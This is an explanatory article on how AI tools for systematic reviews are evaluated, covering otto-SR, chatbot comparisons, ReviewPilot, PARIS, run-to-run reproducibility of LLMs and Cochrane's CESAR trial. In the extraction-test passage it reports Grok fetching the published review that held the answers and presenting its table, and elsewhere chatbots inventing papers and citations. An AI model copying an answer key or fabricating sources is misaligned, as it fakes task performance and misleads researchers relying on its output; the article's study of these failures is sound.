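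Otto-SR's score of 0.98 on RoB 2 can't be compared directly with the kappas of 0.06 to 0.13 that Nyrhi and colleagues found, because the otto-SR team used a different coefficient, Gwet's AC2, which can be high when most studies get the same rating. Suppose reviewers rate five of 100 trials at high risk of bias, and a model flags five other trials instead. They agree on the remaining 90. Under kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so the score is −0.05. Under AC2, it is 9.5%, so the score is 0.89, even though the model missed every high-risk trial. Readers would need to know how many high-risk trials otto-SR caught to interpret the 0.98.

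### Twelve Cochrane reviews, updated

In the fourth phase, Cao, Arora and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analysis of every review in one Cochrane issue. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25). By the usual way of calculating quartiles, this means it wrongly excluded no studies in nine of the 12 reviews and at least one in each of the other three.

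Two people examined every discrepancy, and two human reviewers also checked the screening and extraction output behind the meta-analyses. With the verified data, the result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. These changes depended on both otto-SR's output and human checking, so they do not show what otto-SR would have concluded alone.

A result can also change in significance when the estimate barely changes. If zinc shortened colds by 1.0 day, with a confidence interval of −0.1 to 2.1 days, and one more trial changed that to 0.9 days, with an interval of 0.1 to 1.7, the result would become significant although the estimate had changed by only 0.1 days. A guideline panel would learn more from the old and new estimates than from a count of how many results changed in significance.

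Some of the 50 extra studies may not have been human oversights, because an update can pick up trials published after the original search. The June 2025 version gives a more direct estimate, that the original authors had probably missed a median of two eligible studies per review (interquartile range 1 to 6.5). Contamination is a poor explanation for these finds, because the studies were not on the published lists.

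### What critics said, and what the team changed

Justin Clark of Bond University told *Nature* in June 2025 that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). He pointed out that it did not design the review, search for studies, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. He expected software to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years, but thought a system that could produce a review from scratch would take longer.

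The team's first abstract described a workflow running "from initial search to analysis". The latest abstract claims only three of the most laborious tasks. This is a fair response to Clark because it adds risk of bias and drops the broader claim.

The team has also toned down its claims about speed. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao still described "superhuman performance" and compared two days of otto-SR with about 12 work-years of human effort. Neither claim is in the latest abstract. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026), in *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, note that the 12-year figure assumes one year per review. A review that takes a year to finish may need much more or less than a year of one person's full-time work, so the comparison is only a rough guess.

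Lin and Yeh, who built *meta-pipe* (2026), object that the otto-SR team used an LLM to judge the output and reported no costs. Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that LLMs tend to favour their own output, which makes an LLM judge a concern. The blinded adjudication and the human review of discrepancies partly address this concern, but an LLM that compares answers with the reference could still mark them leniently. Lin and Yeh concede that otto-SR has been shown to work, whereas they have only described a design that could work.

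Outsiders have had little chance to check Otto-SR. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, describes the tool as still unreleased in 2026. The page's compiler spoke to the developers in 2025 but could not assess the tool without access to it.

### Why did six chatbots do so much worse?

Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, published in *Scientific Reports*. They asked six chatbots to repeat their own group's review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. They ran the tests in February and April 2025 with simple prompts, the kind a team with no special training might use.

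The human team had started with 4,362 references and included 18 studies. The best chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 13 of them, ChatGPT found nine, and Grok found eight. Claude responded that it had no access to PubMed and did not attempt the search. In February, an earlier Gemini model had found none of the 18 and invented 30 papers, which shows how quickly such results go out of date. None of the chatbots wrote a good report. Most left out the reference list, and the shortest main text was 487 words.

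Differences between the models explain little of the gap, because both teams used models from about the same time. The tools and tasks differed much more. With otto-SR, software gave the model each record from a completed search. The chatbots had to find the papers and then write an article, neither of which otto-SR did.

The two studies had similar results where their tasks overlapped. When Sollini and colleagues supplied the 18 papers, DeepSeek R1 filled in 93.4% of the table entries correctly, and otto-SR's extraction accuracy was 93.1%. The match is partly luck, because the two teams scored different data in different ways, but it suggests that a capable model could extract data well in either setting once it had the right papers. The setting still mattered. Some chatbots accepted only a few papers at a time, and ChatGPT got just half of the entries right.

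The study could not have found the AI drafts better than the human researchers' work, because graders judged the drafts against the researchers' own published review. They called a section appropriate if at least 70% of it matched the published version, so a sound draft with a different emphasis could have failed. Missing references are a failure by any standard, but the design could not test the title's claim that the human researchers were "superior".

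During the extraction test, the chatbot Grok searched the web, found the published review containing the answers and presented the review's table, so the researchers could not score its response. Such copying would be much harder to detect if a model reworded the table.

The human team had spent about 50 hours on searching and selection, while Gemini took about five minutes. The time saved is likely to be smaller once people have to bring the output up to standard. In Leak-Smith's *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, the AI-assisted version of a rapid review took 23% less time than the human one, but it was less fluent and needed more revisions.

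### ReviewPilot and PARIS

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 system that searches for papers, screens and downloads them, extracts data and sorts the results into categories, but does not pool them. The system gives a reason for each screening decision and a quotation for each extracted value, then checks that the quotation appears in the paper. This check catches invented quotations but not real ones that fail to support the value.

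Xue and colleagues tested screening on 5,614 records from expert reviews of four viral diseases, including 854 eligible papers. They compared ReviewPilot with an earlier system, AgentSLR, and with a single prompt. ReviewPilot had the highest F1 score with all three models tested. They acknowledge that their averaged scores do not show recall separately, but readers can calculate it from two published figures: the average of recall and specificity, and the share of records each system kept.

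| Model | ReviewPilot | AgentSLR | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 89% (97 missed) | 90% (89 missed) | 91% (77 missed) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87% (109 missed) | 91% (74 missed) | 95% (42 missed) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% (77 missed) | 96% (34 missed) | 97% (22 missed) |

With every model, ReviewPilot had the highest F1 score but missed the most eligible papers. Its F1 score was highest because it kept far fewer ineligible papers. It kept 26% to 29% of the records, compared with 35% to 54% for the single prompt. ReviewPilot grades each record on a five-point scale and excludes the bottom two grades, so a team could probably recover some of the missed papers by excluding only the lowest grade. The developers had refined the system using scores from these same records and ran each test only once, so its results on a new review could be worse.

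In two longer runs, ReviewPilot could not obtain the full text of 336 of the 1,705 papers it had kept on uses of LLMs in biomedicine (20%), or of 153 of the 980 it had kept on their uses in human–computer interaction (16%). Tests of single tasks do not measure this loss. Researchers can add the missing PDFs by hand, but a team that did not would lose more papers this way than a reasonably good screener would reject by mistake.

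PARIS, the November 2026 system whose agents pass files to one another, takes a review as far as a draft manuscript. Cruz and colleagues ran it on two topics and then audited the files. They found incomplete retrieval, record counts that changed as they passed between agents, and checkpoint decisions that were unrecorded or delegated. The problems with checkpoint decisions are the most worrying for an auditor, because a person is supposed to take charge at the three checkpoints.

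At one checkpoint, the review of chatbots in education contained only one study from before 2023. Further searches raised that to 19, and PARIS's own quality score for the collection rose from 74.6 to 81.9 out of 100. The score measures features such as how the papers cite one another, so it can reveal a lopsided collection but not what share of the eligible studies the system found. In the other run, PARIS included 123 of 131 records. Most papers returned by an ordinary search are ineligible, so either this search was unusually narrow or the screening was lenient.

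Cruz and colleagues calculate that PARIS fully supports eight of PRISMA's 27 reporting items and partly supports another 11. Only another AI agent has judged the quality of its reviews, and Cruz and colleagues say they have not yet compared them with human reviews. They report that another system, LUMEN, produced results in the same direction as published meta-analyses on 13 outcomes, at a median cost of $22.65 per review. Agreement on direction is a lenient test, since the correct zinc estimate of 1.6 days and the incorrect one of 0.2 days both favour zinc.

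### How often do people make mistakes?

Otto-SR's advantage depends heavily on which people it is compared with. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned participants on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform to sets of 100 abstracts. The table compares their results with other estimates.

| Who screened | Recall |
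|---|---|
| Best of three researchers on unfamiliar topics, in the test by Sanghera and colleagues | 77.5% |
| Graduate-level researchers in the otto-SR test | 81.7% |
| One person, in the 2020 trial | 87% |
| Two people, in the 2020 trial | 97% |
| Two people, according to Elicit | 98% |

Otto-SR's 96.7% would tie with the pairs in the 2020 trial. The comparison is slightly unfair to the otto-SR researchers, whose figure covers full-text screening as well as abstracts, which adds a second chance to miss a study. Even so, the test is stronger evidence that otto-SR can beat capable people new to a topic than that it can beat an experienced review team.

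The same caution applies to data extraction. The researchers in the otto-SR test got 20.3% of data points wrong. In the six live reviews where Claude did the first extraction, the human-only team got 11% wrong. The error rate for independent double extraction was 14% to 16% in the earlier studies that Gartlehner summarised. Definitions of an error vary between studies, but these rates are all high enough to matter when AI output is scored against published human data.

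### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose that 25 trials are eligible for the zinc review, but the original team found only 20. A tool later finds 19 of those 20 and all five that the team missed, for a total of 24. An evaluator who checks the tool against the published list will record a recall of 95%, five false positives and a precision of 79%. In fact, the tool's recall is 96% and its precision is 100%, while the original team's recall was 80%. A weaker tool that found the same 19 trials and none of the missing five would get the same recorded recall and 100% precision, so it would be ranked higher.

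The obvious remedy, having people look again wherever the tool disagrees with the original review, can bias the result towards the tool. Suppose an original review contains 1,000 data points, of which 100 are wrong. A tool and a new human team each extract the data again. Each correctly extracts 820 of the 900 data points that the original team got right and 80 of the 100 it got wrong, for a total of 900. Each repeats the original mistake on the other 20 of those 100, and the tool's errors are unrelated to the new team's.

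| How the evaluator scores them | Tool | New human team |
|---|---|---|
| True number correct | 900 | 900 |
| Match with the original data | 840 | 840 |
| Match after adjudicating only the tool's disagreements | 920 | 888 |
| Match after adjudicating every disagreement | 904 | 904 |

When adjudicators examine only the tool's disagreements with the original, they correct the 80 mistakes that the tool exposed but never see the 20 that it repeated. The tool's 20 wrong answers are therefore counted as correct. The human team answered 16 of those 20 items correctly, but those answers are marked wrong. As a result, two equally accurate extractors appear to be three percentage points apart. Blinding the adjudicators would not help, because the bias comes from which answers they examine.

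This is a risk in otto-SR's second phase if the team chose which original data to adjudicate by comparing them with otto-SR's answers. But an effect of this size could account for only part of the 13-point gap. In the fourth phase, a study that both otto-SR and the Cochrane authors rejected would not have shown up as a discrepancy, so there may be more than 114 eligible studies.

In one small test, the ReviewPilot team compared the system with two human annotators without treating either annotator's decisions as correct. The annotators, both from the team, independently screened 87 biomedical records and 90 on human–computer interaction. On the biomedical records, ReviewPilot agreed with each annotator more than they agreed with each other. On the human–computer interaction records, its agreement with one annotator was higher than the agreement between the two, and its agreement with the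 other was lower. This is a good way to check whether a system screens differently from people, but it would not detect a relevant study that all three missed.

A human-run review can serve as a benchmark if the evaluator measures its errors too. To score the review as well as the AI tools, the evaluator could pool every study that any person or tool selected, add a random sample of the studies they all rejected, and have experts judge each one without knowing who or what had selected it.

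## Do AI-assisted reviews give the same answer twice?

An accuracy score from one run means little if the next run would select different studies. "Reproducible" can refer to several things, and an auditor should ask about each of them:

- Does the same model return the same output when it gets the same input and settings?
- Does the output stay the same after the provider updates or replaces the model?
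- Can another team get the same result by following the published report?
- Does the review reach the same conclusion even if some of its steps come out differently?

A team might get identical decisions from a model all week, then find a year later that the provider has withdrawn the model. Another team might select slightly different trials each time but still reach the same conclusion, that zinc shortens a cold by about a day and a half.

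### Why the same settings can give different answers

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. When the temperature setting, which controls randomness, is zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

In practice it can change, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they add huge quantities of numbers on many processors at once, and the order can differ between runs. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores,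 as "include" and "exclude" might for a borderline abstract, they can change which one the model picks.

Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran eight tasks ten times each on five LLMs configured to be deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent results on every task. They speculate that one cause is that providers process several customers' requests together, so one customer's result can depend on the other requests. The tasks were general and didn't include screening, so the 15% can't be used to estimate how much a review would change. Atıl and colleagues also distinguish agreement in the raw text from agreement in the final answer. The final answer matters more for an audit of screening, because a difference in how the model words its reason doesn't matter if the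 decision is the same.

A fixed seed makes the software draw the same random numbers each time, which helps at temperatures above zero, but it has no effect on rounding. Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, warn that the seed options from OpenAI and Mistral did not guarantee identical output. A fixed seed can also hide how much a model's answers vary. If a model would include a certain trial in six runs out of ten, a team that always uses one seed may see the same answer every time and never learn that other seeds could give a different one.

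A team can instead download a model and run it on its own computers. The provider then cannot change or retire it, and other customers' requests cannot affect its answers. The team still has to keep the same software and preferably the same hardware, because different chips may do the arithmetic in a different order. A local copy may also perform worse than the hosted service. Staudinger and colleagues ran Mistral 7B both ways, and the local copy varied less but wrote worse queries.

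### What repeated runs have found

One of the more favourable results comes from *Reproducibility of AI Recommendations During Title-Abstract Screening*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Sharma, Kamboj and colleagues. They had GPT-5.0 mini screen 1,523 records five times in a row, then five more times at four-hour intervals. The model made the same decision all five times for 90.2% of records in the consecutive runs and 90.9% in the spaced runs. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work for the company that makes the screening platform, call this high reproducibility.

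By the same figures, decisions changed at least once for about 150 records in the first set and about 140 in the second. The abstract does not say how many of those records were eligible studies, which a review team would most want to know. It describes as notable that three of the five runs gave identical decisions for every record. This could mean that the same three runs matched throughout, in which case something was probably different about the other two, since random errors would have affected all five. It could also mean only that at least three runs agreed on each record, which is true of any five yes-or-no decisions.

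Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found much larger differences between models. They had 12 LLMs screen 518 papers from two software engineering reviews five times each, at temperature zero. The models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a paper met each of two inclusion criteria, and a paper needed at least 5 on both to be included. Agreement between runs, measured with Gwet's AC2, ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to a perfect 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B. They used the models through online services between May and October 2025, so online access does not always produce variation.

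Accuracy was usually steadier than that range suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of about two percentage points on one review and one point on the other. Some rating changes, such as from 6 to 7 on the seven-point scale, do not affect the decision. When decisions do change, a new mistake can offset a corrected one. An auditor who compared only the accuracy of two runs could therefore miss many changes to the list of included studies.

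The results of data extraction seem to depend on who runs the model. In *Stability of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, a conference abstract from May 2025, Shree, Farraia and colleagues report that an LLM's answers had varied when they used it on different days. They then tested it twice within one day, extracting 29 variables with the randomness setting at zero. When one person repeated the extraction, between 80% and 100% of the content was the same. When one user was in India and the other in the Netherlands, the range was 65.8% to 95.5%, although both used the same prompts and papers. The cause is unclear, but the two users may have reached different servers or had different account settings.

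Many of the differences between extractions in text fields were harmless because the model had stated the same facts in different words, but differences in numeric fields were errors. To check whether its extractions are stable, a team should therefore compare the numbers exactly and have a person judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

These studies disagree partly because of how researchers measure agreement. In the first set of runs by Sharma and colleagues, pairs of runs agreed on about 95% of the records on average, but all five runs agreed on only 90%. With ten runs, the share on which all agreed would probably have been lower still, even if the model were just as stable. The mix of records also affects agreement. Most records in an ordinary search are obviously irrelevant, and a model screening for the zinc review will reject a paper on tractor maintenance every time.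 A set with many borderline papers gives the model more chances to change its decision between runs.

The form of the output also has a large effect on repeatability. A screener has only two possible answers, so small changes in its scores often don't change its decision. A model that writes a search query can choose among thousands of terms, and adding or omitting one can change hundreds of results.

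### How 99% agreement can change a small review

Suppose a search for studies of zinc returns 10,000 records, including 20 eligible trials, and a team runs the same screener on them twice. The two runs agree on 9,900 records, or 99%, and each run keeps 50 records that the other rejects.

If those 100 disagreements fell at random, there would be an 18% chance that at least one involved an eligible trial. They are unlikely to fall at random, because an eligible trial with a vague abstract is much closer to the model's threshold than a clearly irrelevant paper. Suppose all the trials have equal weight, both runs keep 13 of the eligible trials, each keeps three that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining one. The 13 shared trials show an average benefit of one day. The three that only run 1 keeps show two days, and the three that only run 2 keeps show none.

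| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept | 600 | 600 |
| Eligible trials kept, out of 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Pooled benefit | 1.2 days | 0.8 days |

The decision changed between the two runs for six of the 20 eligible trials (30%), and the pooled benefit is 50% larger in one run than in the other. Nothing in the first three rows would alert an editor to these differences, and even Cohen's kappa is high, at 0.91. A team that reports agreement between runs should therefore report it separately for the eligible studies.

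Keeping every record that either run selected would bring the total to 19 trials and require reading 50 more abstracts, which would take about 25 minutes. It would still miss the twentieth trial, which both runs rejected. Hida and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, in which software acts only on unanimous decisions and people settle the rest. They also recommend that people check a sample of the unanimous decisions, which is the only part of their scheme that could find the twentieth trial.

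### What happens when the provider changes the model?

Providers often sell a model under a general name, such as GPT-4o, that can point to different versions over time. They may also offer dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13. A team that reports only the general name has not identified which version it used.

Staudinger and colleagues show how much this can matter. Using the same seed and a temperature of zero, they asked versions of GPT-3.5 to write a PubMed query for a review of thyroid cancer found at autopsy. They also varied whether the model answered in ordinary text or in JSON, a format that software can read easily.

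| Who or what wrote the query | Records found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The human review team | 198 | 76.5% |
| GPT-3.5-1106, ordinary text | 78 | 35.3% |
| GPT-3.5-1106, JSON | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-0125, ordinary text | 370 | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5-0125, JSON | 3 | 0% |

These results come from one review and an old family of models, so the sizes of the differences can't be generalized. But a team could easily leave the output format out of its report, and here changing it turned a mediocre search into a useless one. The last query required every result to be a meta-analysis, when the review needed autopsy studies.

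Nobody can repeat a run once the provider has retired the model. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat software engineering experiments from 2024 that used OpenAI models. Of the 18 studies that seemed to have complete materials, they could run five. They partly reproduced two of those and fully reproduced none. The most common obstacles were missing files and unspecified versions of supporting software, but at least four of the 18 studies depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn.

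Ten of the 18 sets of materials did not specify the exact model version. In one case, the original researchers had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the version, and their best result in 15 runs was 56%. They cannot tell whether the model, some other part of the set-up or the original measurement caused the difference. OpenAI has said that it does not change dated versions in ways that affect their output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown how well it keeps this promise.

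### Can another team repeat the work from the report?

The dispute over LLM-written database queries began when researchers failed to reproduce a result, and it turned out to be mostly about undocumented steps. The original 2023 experiment used the ChatGPT website, and its report did not give the temperature or seed. Staudinger and colleagues could not find out how the original team separated each query from the surrounding chat, so they wrote their own procedure. About 16% of the 11,200 queries they generated had misplaced brackets.

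In their reply, Wang and colleagues reran the same version of GPT-3.5 but rejected invalid queries and asked again, up to 20 times per topic. With one prompt, average recall rose from 13.9% to 51.1%, very close to the 50.4% in the original experiment. With the other four prompts, recall was higher than in the original experiment, in one case by more than 30 percentage points. The missing checks therefore mattered a great deal, but the rerun did not reproduce the original pattern of results.

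The gap was even larger for a method that builds a query from one known relevant study. On a second collection of reviews, Staudinger and colleagues chose that study at random and got a recall of 3.5%. Wang and colleagues, following the 2023 experiment, used the best example and got 64.4%. If "best" means the study that led to the highest score, a team starting a new review could not know which study to choose, so its recall may be closer to 3.5%.

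Some of the people who ran the 2023 experiment also wrote the reply, so they knew steps that readers of the published report did not. Using that knowledge is a reasonable way to find out what went wrong, but it is not evidence that an outside team could have repeated the work from the report alone.

Searches with AI assistants are even harder to repeat. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) found that Elicit's selection of the 500 most relevant papers was less transparent and less reproducible than a database search. A keyword query either matches a record or doesn't, but a ranked list of fixed length can lose a paper when higher-ranking ones are added to the index. Aaron Tay, a librarian, notes that searching by similarity of meaning is often less reproducible than keyword searching, and that users can rarely tell why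 one paper ranks above another.

Lau and Golder also show how little it can take to change a decision. One study met all the criteria for a review of breast reconstruction, but Elicit excluded it because it scored 4.8 and Elicit kept only studies that scored more than 4.8.

Elicit has since described its systematic review product as "reproducible, traceable, and auditable at every step". A record of what the software did makes a review traceable and lets an auditor check each decision. But showing that the search is reproducible would require repeating it from different accounts and on different dates, then publishing how much the results overlap.

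General chatbots did worse in Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*. In August and September 2024, librarians put two standard questions to six tools and then asked each tool for more papers. ChatGPT gave them 177 citations in all, 154 of them distinct, and most of those did not exist. Perplexity gave 334, only 46 of them distinct. A PubMed query with the same date limit would have given every librarian the same list. The librarians did not all have the same version of each tool, which would account for some of the variation, and the tools are now two years old.

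### Are human reviews any more repeatable?

Human reviews set a lower standard for replicability than their reputation suggests. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated parts of ten reviews published in November 2020. Two search specialists reran the database searches, and two experienced reviewers selected the studies from the full texts, extracted the data and calculated the main result. At first, none of them knew what the original teams had found.

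In about half of the 43 searches that could be compared, the number of records differed from the original by more than 10%, probably because of syntax errors, unreported limits and details such as the platform's default settings. The two specialists also differed from each other by that much in 14 of 45 searches. The reviewers disagreed with the original teams on 13 of 185 full texts (7%). Two runs of GPT-5.0 mini disagreed less often, but on a list of mostly irrelevant abstracts, which are easier to judge than full texts.

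In eight of the ten reviews, the new estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Only one result changed in direction or statistical significance, and that change disappeared once the team corrected its own mistakes. So most of these reviews reached the same conclusion despite the differences in their numbers. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that comparing direction and significance is a crude test, which could miss that a benefit had become too small to matter to patients.

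The sample was also unusually favourable. Only ten of 300 reviews met the entry requirements, which included full search strategies and data for each study. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, found that only one review in 100 gave enough detail to reproduce all its searches. Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021), in *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews*, repeated part of a single review and found that the original team had included some ineligible studies and missed some eligible ones.

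Ordinary search software can also be inconsistent. According to *Cross sectional analysis of clinical trials search results for cancer patients*, identical searches of ClinicalTrials.gov and two Canadian registers, made within five minutes of each other, returned different numbers of trials.

The comparison with human teams therefore gives little support for requiring AI output to be identical every time. It does support requiring better reporting, because vague eligibility criteria and incomplete search details caused much of the variation between those teams.

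### Should a stable but wrong system pass?

A program that rejects every record gives the same answers every time but finds no relevant studies. Some real models are about as accurate as such a program. On the smaller of the two reviews that Hida and colleagues used, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.2 3B were 61.1% accurate in all five runs, exactly what rejecting every paper would score. Llama 3.3 70B, the most consistent model in the test, was 66.8% accurate on the larger review, where rejecting every paper would score 67.6%.

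Stability is still useful because an auditor can measure a stable system's errors once and expect them to recur. If the zinc screener rejects every abstract that mentions only "early treatment", someone can spot the pattern and correct the prompt. A screener that rejects such abstracts only occasionally is harder to diagnose, and testing a single run may overstate the screener's accuracy.

But running an erratic screener again can find studies it missed the first time. Suppose two screeners each find 80% of the eligible studies. One misses the same four trials out of 20 every time, so running it again finds nothing new. The other misses a different four each time. If its misses are unrelated between runs, keeping every study selected in either of two runs raises recall to 96%. A review team should prefer the second screener, although it would do worse on any test of consistency.

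A system that gives wrong results or has low recall should therefore fail, even if its runs agree closely. An accurate system that varies a little deserves more tolerance. If each of ten runs finds at least 97% of the eligible studies and the pooled result hardly changes, requiring identical output would exclude a useful tool for variation that good human reviews also show.

If a system's answers vary between runs, a team can run it several times and report the results it likes, as it can with reworded prompts. The protocol should therefore fix the number of runs and the rule for combining them. If the team will use only one run, any minimum recall should apply to the worst run in the validation test, because the team cannot know whether its own run will be a good or bad one. Cochrane's CESAR study includes a ten-run test.

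### What a team should keep for a later check

Reporting checklists include the model's name, version and prompt, but these aren't enough to check the work once the model is no longer available.

| What to keep | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The records exactly as the model received them, including any without abstracts | Running another model on the same input |
| Every prompt, with any examples and system instructions | Finding a misleading instruction |
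| The dated model version, provider, run dates, temperature, seed and output format | Telling whether a later run used the same set-up |
| Every raw output, including failed and repeated attempts | Checking the decisions without the model |
| The code and software versions, and the rule for combining runs | Recalculating the list of included studies |
| Human decisions, with a note of whether the person had seen the model's answer | Separating human errors from the model's |
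| The labelled records from the validation test | Testing a replacement model |

The raw outputs are the most valuable item because they remain useful whatever the provider does. If a model screened 10,000 records five times and gave a 100-word reason each time, the file would be a few tens of megabytes. Ten years later, an auditor could sample the exclusions and compare each reason with the abstract. A newer model could also screen the same records, and people could read those on which the models disagree. This would test whether the original decisions were right, which matters more than whether the old model would make them again.

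A team using a search assistant should export the full list of results on the day of the search, since nobody may be able to retrieve it again. If a vendor does not disclose its prompts or model versions, an outsider can still check the decisions but cannot repeat the process, and the team should state this in the report.

Published archives do not always work. Angermeir and colleagues looked at papers whose materials had earned an official reusability badge, and about a year later half no longer met the badge's requirements. Before publication, a review team can guard against this by asking a colleague outside the project to rebuild the flow diagram and the list of included studies from the archived files alone.

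## How can an AI tool be audited while a review is under way?

A team that tests its AI tool during a review can still correct mistakes, whereas an outsider who checks a good archive years later may find them after doctors have acted on the review's conclusions. Such tests would also help other teams choose tools. Many people in the 2022 survey of automation users had abandoned a tool, and Tahmasebi and colleagues note that the biggest barrier was reviewers' limited knowledge of how well a given tool performed, rather than poor accuracy.

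### How CESAR works

Cochrane is testing two commercial AI tools in 10 to 15 of its own review updates, in a study called CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods). The design comes from the adaptive platform trials that tested COVID-19 treatments. In a platform trial, several treatments share one control group, and researchers can drop a treatment that does badly or add a new one without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is human-only work. Under the study's protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), two trained researchers complete each step of the control independently. This is a stricter comparison than in Gartlehner's earlier study of data extraction, where the second person only checked the first one's work.

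Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers. Its staff first rejected tools that were not yet available, had never been evaluated or would cost too much to use widely, which left 18. They scored these on alignment with RAISE, past evaluations, usability and the developer's commitment to support, giving the first two double weight. The nine highest-scoring tools went to seven volunteers from the AI methods group that Cochrane runs with three other review organisations. Two tools dropped out because they lacked public evaluations, and the volunteers independently ranked the other seven. The winners were Nested Knowledge and Evidence Prime's Laser AI. The remaining five are on a reserve list.

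Cochrane based these decisions on what the developers submitted, without using the tools, and stresses that selection is not an endorsement. A high score for following RAISE did not guarantee a place. Gartlehner gave the scores out of 10 in an April 2026 talk to the National Academies committee, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. Nested Knowledge scored highest, at 8, but Laser AI scored 6, below otto-SR, Elicit and ASReview at 7. One reason may be that Cochrane preferred tools that handle both screening and data extraction. The only open-source tool among the final seven was not selected because it does not extract data.

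The study covers three tasks: screening titles and abstracts, screening full texts, and extracting data. For each task, the researchers compare the human-only method with a semi-automated one and a fully automated one. They assign tools to updates by block randomisation, which shuffles the order within small groups so that each tool is used about equally often. In a block of four updates, for example, each tool might be assigned to two, in random order. Recall varies so much between reviews that, without randomisation, one tool could look better just because it was assigned easier topics. With so few updates, that could still happen by chance. The variation in recall is also a reason to compare any tool added late with human work on the same updates rather than on earlier ones.

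Besides accuracy, the researchers measure usability and the total time from starting a task to having a verified output. Total time is a sensible measure because it includes the time people spend checking. They also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much recall varies. The results would be more useful if they also showed how often the runs miss the same studies.

CESAR sorts mistakes into three classes. As in the earlier extraction study, major errors are those that could lead to a wrong conclusion, such as the mislabelled standard error in the zinc example. Moderate errors would not lead to a wrong conclusion, and inconsequential differences would probably not affect how anyone interprets the data. The researchers also plan to follow errors through to the pooled results and the certainty ratings. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?*,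 calls this the first study that aims to measure those downstream effects. The otto-SR team had recalculated pooled results only from data that people had verified.

No interim results seem to be public as of early December 2026. Cochrane had planned interim analyses for mid-year, and in a 16 September report it still expected findings "later in the year".

Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, fund the study. Cochrane has also paid both developers a small amount to take part, which let it put its requirements on data protection and intellectual property into a binding contract. The main conflict of interest is that Gartlehner, who leads the study, holds a post at RTI International, a research institute that has a partnership with Nested Knowledge and bought a stake in the company in 2024. Gartlehner declared this in the April talk and reported no personal ties to either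 tool. Gartlehner is also a convenor of the Cochrane AI methods group, but Cochrane does not name the seven members who ranked the tools.

Random allocation and limits set in advance reduce the risk of bias, but someone still has to decide whether an error is major or moderate. Readers of the eventual results should check whether the people who judged the errors knew which tool had made them.

### When does a tool have to leave the study?

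Each measure of accuracy has two limits, one for the tool's measured result and one for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The researchers stop using a tool if it crosses either limit. The limits published in June in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) differ from those in Gartlehner's April slides on data extraction.

| Measure | Stop if the result is | Stop if the upper confidence limit is |
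|---|---|---|
| Recall in screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity in full-text screening | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Recall in data extraction | Below 90% (April) or 92% (June) | Below 98% (April) or 97% (June) |
| Major errors in data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2.5% (April) or 2% (June) |
| System Usability Scale, a questionnaire scored out of 100 | Below 57 | Below 75 |

The protocol's abstract agrees with the slides on the three tasks, the human-only control and the plan to drop weak tools, but it omits the limits. A team that wants to use those limits should take them from the full protocol, which came out in August, after both tables.

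The recall limits come from Flemyng's survey. Three-quarters of respondents expected recall above the lower limit, and three-quarters expected it below the higher one. Gartlehner cites the earlier extraction study for major errors and a statistics handbook for usability. The slides give no source for the specificity limits, although Flemyng says that RAISE and advice from the AI methods group also informed the thresholds.

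Limits based on expectations can be stricter than human performance would justify. In the earlier extraction study, the human-only team correctly extracted 86.5% of the available data and the AI-assisted team 89.4%. If CESAR measures recall in the same way, both teams would have failed even the April limit of 90%. The researchers could therefore drop a tool that did better than the people it was meant to help. Readers should be able to see this if the researchers report the shared human comparison next to the limits.

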